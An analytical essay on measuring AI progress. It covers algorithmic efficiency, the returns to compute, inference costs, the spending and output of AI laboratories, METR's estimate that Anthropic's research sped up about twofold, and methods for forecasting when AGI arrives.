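Measured progress can therefore continue without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a transformer design that is always twice as efficient as the ordinary transformer. As compute budgets grow, its advantage over the LSTM rises by 63% a year, while its advantage over the ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The 63% is therefore not a forecast of future inventions. Some of the growth in A would also stop if C stopped growing, so the two factors aren't really separate.

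The evidence for this comes from very small models. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, but the conclusions concern models trained with at least 100,000 times as many. Ho finds the argument plausible but incomplete, because it can't easily explain recent gains made without much extra training compute. Better data explains those gains more naturally.

### Diminishing returns or steady progress?

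The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that compute brings very poor returns. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling, halving a model's loss (its error in predicting text) took about a million times as much compute. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, it grows as the 1/20th power of compute. Computer scientists usually regard a method that scales this badly as brute force.

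Ord adds that better algorithms only divide the compute required by a constant and don't improve how it scales. That may be true of most small improvements, but the transformer seems to be an exception, since its advantage grows with scale. Ord also makes the returns look worse by measuring total loss, which includes error that no model can avoid. Gundlach and colleagues put this unavoidable loss at 1.9 in their own experiments. If it were the same in OpenAI's study, a fall in loss from 6 to 3 would remove nearly three quarters of the avoidable error.

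The larger disagreement is over what a fixed gain is worth. METR (2026) distinguishes log-linear returns, in which each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points, from a power law, in which it multiplies the result by the same factor. One set of models can show both patterns, depending on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizons rise exponentially with their capability score:

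time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Since capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of ln E, the horizon grows as E to the power 3.69 × 0.168, or 0.62. A tenfold rise in effective compute therefore multiplies the length of task a model can complete by about 4. Returns still diminish, but at Ord's 1/20th power a tenfold rise would improve accuracy by only 12%. The exponent is uncertain, ranging from 0.44 to 0.74 across the three Llama families.

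Better methods more than made up for the diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues' trend implies that horizons grew 7.6-fold a year, while training costs grew about 3.5-fold, so the horizon per training dollar roughly doubled every year. Someone who values a task by the hours it would take a person can therefore call the progress steady or even improving. The return would be smaller if we also counted the research that produced the better methods.

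Ord accepts much of this. He calls progress per year impressive and allows that financial returns may scale far better than technical scores. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests this could happen, for example, if a $100,000 query solves a research problem that a $100 query can't. A small gain in ability would then be worth a great deal, but an average over many tasks would hide that value.

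In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a reader pointed to an OpenAI chart showing the company's compute and revenue both tripling each year. Ord doubts that the compute caused the revenue, since growing sales also pay for more chips. He is right that the chart can't show how much an extra dollar of compute would earn. He expects the boost from scaling to roughly halve, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027. The ECI's steady pace through October 2026 is consistent with his forecast, because he expected little slowing that year.

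### Research productivity

Compute is only one of the inputs to better methods. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured what researchers contribute:

research productivity = growth rate of ideas ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" infers the growth of ideas from results, such as the density of computer chips or output per unit of labour and capital. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. Doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

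For AI, the growth rate of A can serve as a proxy for the growth of ideas. Suppose A triples every year while a laboratory's research staff doubles from 100 to 200 to 400. The growth rate, ln 3, stays at 1.10, but growth per researcher falls from 0.011 to 0.0055 to 0.0027. Sustaining the same rate of progress takes twice as many researchers each year, and progress will slow if the laboratory can't keep doubling its staff or replacing people with machines.

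A related measure, the returns to research, is how much A rises when cumulative research effort doubles. If A rises by a factor of 2^r, the returns are r. If cumulative effort doubles each year, r is 1.6 when A grows threefold a year and 3.3 when it grows tenfold. Many models of self-improving AI predict runaway progress when r is above 1. Ho warns that the gains these models attribute to researchers came partly from larger training runs, so the true r may be much lower.

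The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, gives a rare direct measurement of progress per hour of work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimates that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the full 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours. Comparing the hours spent on early and late improvements would show whether ideas in the contest are getting harder to find, but METR calls even the 16-hour average very uncertain.

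### Adding the cost of inference

Effective compute as defined above leaves out inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model. Suppose one model costs $100 million to train and $1 per task, while another reaches the same ability with $10 million of training and $3 per task. The second looks ten times as efficient by training cost, but it costs more in total beyond 45 million tasks.

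Reasoning models make this a practical problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute but greatly raised inference costs. An analyst who records that as a tenfold rise in A omits the higher inference costs. Analysts can avoid this by comparing models at a fixed inference budget, or by adding training cost per task to inference cost per task.

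Ord also used OpenAI's charts for o1 to compare the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. He estimated that matching the inference gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and that better training methods can more than double the slope. His estimate is therefore weak evidence about current models.

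### Falling prices and an expensive frontier

In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given AI capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. The nearly 390-fold fall on ARC-AGI-1 was much faster than usual. Benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small distilled models tend to do better on them than in ordinary use.

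Buyers of frontier models pay for abilities that no cheaper model has yet. In spring 2026 Todd reported that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart to work out what agents cost per hour of human work they replace.

| Worker | Cost per hour on easier tasks | Cost per hour near its limit |
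|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

An agent near its limit fails about half the time, so an hour of successful work from o3 would cost about $700. Ord concluded that hourly costs at the frontier were probably rising exponentially and that part of METR's trend came from heavier spending. He had data on only a few models, and he suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

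A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, finds that the cost of AI relative to human labour hasn't risen across successive frontier models. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 an hour at the human wage Ord uses. The capped analysis is better evidence than Ord's chart about what drove the trend, because it holds relative spending fixed. But it doesn't show that the hardest tasks are cheap. A typical mathematical result from OpenAI's October release cost an estimated $100 to $1,000.

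How long a buyer has to wait can be estimated from the two prices. If a task costs $1,000 when a model can first do it and a customer will pay $50, the price must fall 20-fold. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, that takes 16 to 22 months. If the starting price of frontier tasks doubled every year, the wait would grow by about four or five months each year, and everyday use would fall further behind the published records.

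## Judging a single laboratory's output against its spending

A single laboratory can get much more for its money than the field as a whole by copying what others have published, or much less if its own research projects fail. Any judgment of its performance also depends on what the assessor counts as its output.

### What a laboratory produces

| Output | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
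| Papers | Findings the laboratory shares | Secret work, and how much each finding matters |
| Model ability | The combined result of the research | Ideas borrowed from others, and research that hasn't paid off yet |
| Code | Engineering activity | Whether anyone needed the code |
| Experiments | The number of ideas tested | Whether the ideas were good |
| Revenue | What customers will pay | Benefits that customers get for less than they are worth, and research without a product |

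Paper counts were always a crude measure of output, and AI has made them worse. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on one day in October 2026, but that count is a very poor guide to how productive its staff were that month.

Counting experiments can also overstate a laboratory's progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The extra ideas may be worse than the ones they would have tried anyway. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month and 5 of them give a useful result. With AI's help, it runs 300 more a month, and 3 of those give a useful result. It now runs four times as many experiments, but its useful results have risen only from 5 to 8.

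Model ability is the closest of the five to the subject of this inquiry. It is also slow to appear, and DeepMind's history shows how much a judgment of a laboratory can depend on when it is made.

### DeepMind in the 2010s

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. British law required DeepMind to publish accounts, so outsiders could see roughly what a large AI laboratory cost. DeepMind lost $154 million in 2016, $341 million in 2017 and $572 million in 2018. Its staff costs were about £398 million in 2018.

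By then its programs had learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen images, beaten Lee Sedol at Go, and mastered chess and shogi. In December 2018 its AlphaFold program came first in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. A month later DeepMind announced that another program, AlphaStar, had beaten professional players of the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

In *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Gary Marcus (2019) objected that DeepMind had put most of this money into one technique, deep reinforcement learning, and that the resulting skills were narrow. AlphaStar had trained on one map with one of the game's three races, and DeepMind would have had to retrain it for another map or race. Researchers at Vicarious had already found that a program trained with one of DeepMind's methods played the Atari game *Breakout* far worse once they moved the paddle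 up by a few pixels.

Marcus was right that nothing DeepMind had built by 2019 could do a wide variety of cognitive work. The models that led most directly to today's general-purpose systems came from OpenAI, which had released GPT-2 six months before he wrote.

The criticism came too early to be a fair judgment of the investment. In 2020 a new version of AlphaFold predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments. DeepMind later published more than 200 million predictions for free, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind lost about $1.7 billion from 2016 to 2019. If determining one structure by experiment costs $100,000, AlphaFold would have offset those losses by replacing 17,000 experiments, or about one for every 12,000 predictions. Many predictions guide experiments instead of replacing them, so this calculation gives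 only a rough idea of the scale of the benefit.

AlphaFold is a narrow system, so it doesn't refute the complaint about generality, but later events partly do. Reinforcement learning, which Marcus thought had received too much of the money, became a main part of training reasoning models. Google merged DeepMind with its other large AI group in 2023, and the combined laboratory's Gemini 4 Argon was within three points of the leaders on the ECI in October 2026. But Gemini also depends on the transformer, which researchers elsewhere in Google invented, and on much larger budgets than DeepMind had in 2019.

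DeepMind's reported profits are a poor measure of its output. In 2020 it made a profit of £44 million, after a loss of £477 million the year before, because its revenue had tripled to £826 million. That revenue came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the profit depended largely on what Alphabet decided to pay its own laboratory. DeepMind's costs are more useful to an assessor because these internal payments don't affect them.

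### What Anthropic spends and earns

Anthropic has outside customers, so its revenue is better evidence of what its work is worth. Its spending is harder to compare with a rival's, because total spending on computing includes the cost of serving users as well as research. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic spent about $7 billion on computing in 2025 and OpenAI spent $16 billion. The two companies' best models were less than a point apart on the ECI in June 2026, so by total spending Anthropic appears to have reached about the same ability for less than half the money. But about half of OpenAI's computing went to serving users. If Anthropic had used nearly all of its own for research, the two companies' spending on research computing would have been almost equal.

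A growing laboratory's accounts also set the cost of the next model against the income from the last one. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion developing a model. The next year the model earns $2 billion after the cost of running it for customers, while the laboratory spends $5 billion developing its successor. The accounts for that year show a loss of $3 billion, although the first model earned twice what it cost to develop. Nobody can judge whether the $5 billion was well spent until the successor has been on sale for a while.

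In spring 2026 Todd reported that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

The combined revenue of several companies can grow at an increasing rate even if no single company's growth rate rises. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up an increasing share of the total.

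Revenue probably understates what the models are worth to customers, because competition from open-source models holds prices down, as Todd points out. Revenue can also rise when a company hires more salespeople or when customers start using a year-old model.

Revenue is both an output of a laboratory's work and an input that funds more of it. Epoch AI notes that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing power faster than the world's total has grown. They can't do so indefinitely, because once the top laboratories use a large share of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make more.

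### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a laboratory's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try those models.

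METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Models that never went on sale were dated from the day they became available to most employees. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of fitting the index | 1.1× to 2.9× |
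| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects how precise the index is.

METR also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

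Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

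Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

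Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Small differences mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed.

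### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If so, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

To reach such a figure, an assessor compares how fast each input grew before and after progress sped up. An input that kept growing at its old rate can't explain the speed-up, however large it has become. METR was confident for this reason that training compute wasn't the cause. Hiring is harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher called it probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff didn't agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Its reasons for this view are redacted.

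Compute for experiments is a separate input from compute for training, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave it too little weight. He uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed for progress in methods:

progress in methods = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to double their computing power. If it does, progress doubles, with labour contributing 55% of the gain and compute 45% on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to research compute.

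Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, without figures for how much the company added. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, which made it more expensive to match every gain in labour with more compute. If Anthropic added less compute than he assumes, AI's share is larger.

Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the labour nor the chips, and METR's 80% is reasonable. Tadepalli's division is more useful for working out what would happen if a government limited research compute. It may also be relevant to Anthropic's threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes that threshold as a doubling plausibly attributable to AI and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

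### A larger model, a slow start or a new trend

Anthropic's scores jumped with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. One rival explanation of the speed-up, which some commentators suspected, is that the company had trained an unusually large model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it.

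A one-off jump and a lasting increase in pace look alike at first. Suppose an index has been rising by 8 points a year, and a one-off jump adds 7 points the next year. That year's gain is 15 points, or 1.9 times the old rate. If the index then returns to 8 points a year, the average over the two years is 11.5, or 1.4 times the old rate. If the pace has increased, the second year brings another 15 points.

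The unreleased models begin to provide that second test. Scores kept rising with them after Mythos Preview, and Mowshowitz notes that including the latest internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also found that, with these models, a lasting change looked more plausible than a single jump. A few months of data aren't enough to be sure, especially as Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation.

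The lower figure for all developers together is harder to explain away. METR suggests it may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An ordinary slow period before October 2025 would have a similar effect to scores that were too low. If the measured rate in that period was a quarter below the company's normal pace, a true speed-up of 1.4 would appear as 1.9.

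Public scores give this reading some support. From late 2024 into October 2026, the best ECI score from any company rose fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year, with no obvious change in pace a year ago. Anthropic could have moved from behind that trend to slightly ahead of it without the frontier itself moving twice as fast. However, the public scores exclude unreleased models, so a recent acceleration inside the companies would show up in them late.

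### From eight times the code to faster progress

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) worked out what it might mean for research, starting with a standard formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas:

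research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at a half. If code rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, research output per person rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of other work with more code. Kwa also calculated the gain under other assumptions. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers would have spent less of their time coding as it got easier, so AI must have made each hour of coding 23 times as productive to produce eight times the code. The gain is then 2.75. If they are good substitutes, researchers would have spent 83% of their time coding, at 4.8 times the old speed, and the gain is 2.9. The two results are close by mathematical coincidence, because the assumption has almost no effect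 when output rises by a factor of about e², or 7.4. It would matter more for a larger rise.

These figures rule out a complete bottleneck. If all research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who split their time equally between the two could at most have doubled their output of each.

Much of the new code may be worth less than the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa combines this adjustment with a model in which AI helps less with the most important code, and gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. People also write code they would not have bothered with before. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. His central estimate for the gain from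 coding agents is about 2.5.

A further objection came from a reader of Kwa's post, who said his product team could test ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before.

More productive researchers don't speed up models by the same factor. Experiments still need chips, so under Greenblatt's formula a 2.8-fold gain in labour with unchanged compute makes methods improve 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). The models also improve because of growth in training compute, which better coding doesn't affect. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and methods used to improve sixfold a year. If methods now improve 1.8 times as fast, the growth of effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, is:

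(ln 5 + 1.8 × ln 6) ÷ (ln 5 + ln 6) = 1.4 times the old rate

The table repeats the calculation for two polls of Anthropic's staff. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. In informal polls in October, staff put the gain from the best internal model at about twelve times on average.

| | Eightfold code | March poll | October poll |
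|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in labour | 2.8× | 4× | 12× |
| Speed at which methods improve | 1.8× | 2.1× | 3.9× |
| Speed at which models improve | 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.5× |

Cotra works in the opposite direction, from the pace of progress to the gain in labour. If AI has doubled or nearly doubled the pace, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. She treats labour and experiments as equally important, so the gain in labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she suggests that sustaining the pace may now take a gain of about ten times. That is close to the staff's figure of twelve, but the agreement is weak evidence because she starts from METR's disputed doubling.

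The polls are weak evidence too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a fourfold gain as one that leaves the company as well off as if its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

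The wording of the question also matters. In a wider survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's figures on agent use measure how much AI its researchers use, not how much more they discover. In August, it recorded 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent-workday had been as productive as a human one, total labour would have risen about fourfold and, by the calculation above, progress about 1.6-fold. If it had been a quarter as productive, labour would have risen 1.8-fold and progress only 1.2-fold.

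A comparison with METR's estimate has to use model ability. In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI's best score rose from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 11 points a year. It then rose to 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 or 17 points a year. The second pace is 1.5 times the first, a ratio somewhat below METR's main estimate for Anthropic and slightly above its estimate for all developers together.

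Three models give only two intervals to compare, which is very little data. The last model is also a more expensive Pro version, which makes the later pace look faster. Given the uncertainty in the scores of o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.2, so these public scores are compatible with both a doubling at OpenAI and no acceleration.

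## Turning inputs and trends into a date

To turn a rate of progress into a date, a forecaster must define what counts as AGI and assume how long that rate will last. Forecasters have used four kinds of evidence: how long people have already tried to build AGI, how much compute a mind might need, how fast AI test scores are rising, and how much AI speeds up its own development.

### Past effort as failed trials

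Someone who knew nothing about today's models could still forecast when AGI will arrive from how long ambitious research projects usually take. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956. Each year she hears only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks how likely she should think it is that AGI will be built by the end of 2036.

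He starts from a rule that Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and all values of that chance are equally likely at the outset. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is then 1/(n + 2). If each year of research counts as a trial, and 64 had failed by 2020, the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the following year and about a 20% chance in the following sixteen. But the same rule would have given it a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

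Davidson therefore chooses the chance on the first trial, 1/N, by looking at comparable projects. In his standard version:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n)

chance of success within the next m trials = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%. The evidence for N is weak, as Davidson says. One of his comparisons uses 11 major goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached, in a median of 75 years. He considers any N from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, which gives chances from 8.9% down to 1.5%. The starting year matters much less. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

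A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as a trial. He set the first-trial chance so that the estimate would stay the same for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research. Judging by published papers, AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so each year contained ln 1.11 ÷ ln 1.043 = 2.5 times as many trials as in an average field. The 64 failed years then count as 159 failed trials and the next 16 years as 40 trials, and the chance rises to 40 ÷ 498, or 8%. It rises because the extra future trials increase the estimate by more than the extra past failures reduce it.

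Counting 1% increases in the largest training run raises the estimate further if spending grows quickly. With N = 300, Davidson got a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest run that year cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. His central figure for this version was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to calculations that start counting only when computers became roughly comparable to the brain. Averaging all the versions, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

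Compute has since grown much faster than he assumed in his cautious case. There, he allowed for the largest training run to grow about 2,000-fold between GPT-3 and 2036, with the price of compute falling a hundredfold and spending rising twentyfold. Grok 4, released in July 2025, already used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3.

One objection is that the chance of developing AGI changes from year to year. AGI may require several separate abilities, in which case success was very unlikely in 1957 and became more likely later. Davidson tested a model like this, in which the yearly chance starts near zero and overtakes the constant-chance model's after 25 to 50 years, but the two models give similar results for 2036.

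A worse problem is that the method leaves out everything AI systems can do. By the end of 2026, six more yearly trials have failed, so the estimated chance of AGI in the next year falls from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. In those six years the field went from GPT-3 to a model with which a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis. The method is still useful for answering people who think 70 years of failure make AGI very unlikely soon. In Davidson's framework, someone can put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they would have believed in 1956 that the work would probably take centuries.

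### Compute compared with the brain

Another approach is to estimate how much compute AGI needs and then project when developers will have it. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at Open Philanthropy, which also published Davidson's report. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much calculation the human brain does, worked out how much compute it would take to train a neural network of that power, and reduced the total over time to allow for better methods. She then projected when a developer could afford the training run.

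If growth is steady, the last step is a division:

years = log₁₀(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

The compute needed is very uncertain. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in the first 30 years of life. Cotra estimated that all nervous systems did 10^41 operations during evolution. She weighted several such estimates and got a median date of around 2050.

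Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines why that date now looks too late. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but she mainly underestimated how fast methods would improve. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while later data from Epoch AI suggested a factor of 3. She also left out longer training runs. Because of these two differences, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

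Crossing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth but only 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. With a 2020 start, the faster rate moves the arrival date from 2041 to 2031. This calculation is simpler than Cotra's, but a fuller one gives a similar date. John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's later model, which built on Cotra's and included AI speeding up research, and got a date of about 2030.

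Cotra based her figure for methods mostly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't practise directly on a task that no system can yet do. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this weakness at the time, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for such quantities.

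The method is still unreliable with the newer figure, because estimates of progress in methods range from 1.57-fold to 60-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, the same gap closes in 2033 using Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57, and in 2027 using Ho's best guess of 10. The anchors are also hard to test. GPT-4 took about twenty times the compute of a human childhood and early adulthood and wasn't AGI, so this anchor was too low by an unknown factor.

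### Extending a trend to a threshold

Forecasters can avoid guessing about brains by extending the results of tests. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project argued that benchmark trends had become better evidence of how much effective compute AGI needs. METR's time horizons are a natural choice, because a length of task is easier to relate to a job than an index score is:

date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

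The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. It counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. The three doubling times are METR's original estimate and its later estimates for models released since 2023 and since 2024.

| Threshold | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 89 days |
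|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | Spring 2028 | Mid-2027 | Early 2027 |
| One month, 80% success | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2028 | Late 2027 |
| One year, 50% success | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2028 | Late 2027 |
| One year, 80% success | Mid-2032 | End of 2029 | Autumn 2028 |
| Three years, 80% success | Spring 2033 | Mid-2030 | Early 2029 |

These dates span six years, though all come from the same model's results. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 3.4 doublings, which take about two years at the slowest pace and ten months at the fastest. Tripling the threshold adds only 1.6 doublings. The doubling time matters most when the threshold is far away, because any error in estimating it adds up with each remaining doubling.

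Forecasters revise these settings. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. These changes were among the reasons his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

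The threshold is mostly a guess, as Lifland and colleagues conceded in August. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, supposed that AI would roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies once models reached horizons of about six months. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had already doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, when the longest horizons were around a working week. If METR is right, the essay's threshold was about 25 times too high.

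The AI Futures Project expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings would then take 1,310 days in total, and the horizon would become infinite in autumn 2029. With a constant doubling time, the horizon on that date would be about six working years. In December 2025, switching from the accelerating curve to an exponential one made Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder five years later, moving it to 2034.

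The essay on time horizons predicted the opposite, a return to doubling every seven months during 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had quickly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning, and couldn't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their total compute. The argument is plausible, but METR's results showed no slowdown by November.

Forecasters can extrapolate other trends instead of time horizons. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the revenue of frontier AI companies was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but notes that every earlier technology industry that grew so fast eventually levelled off.

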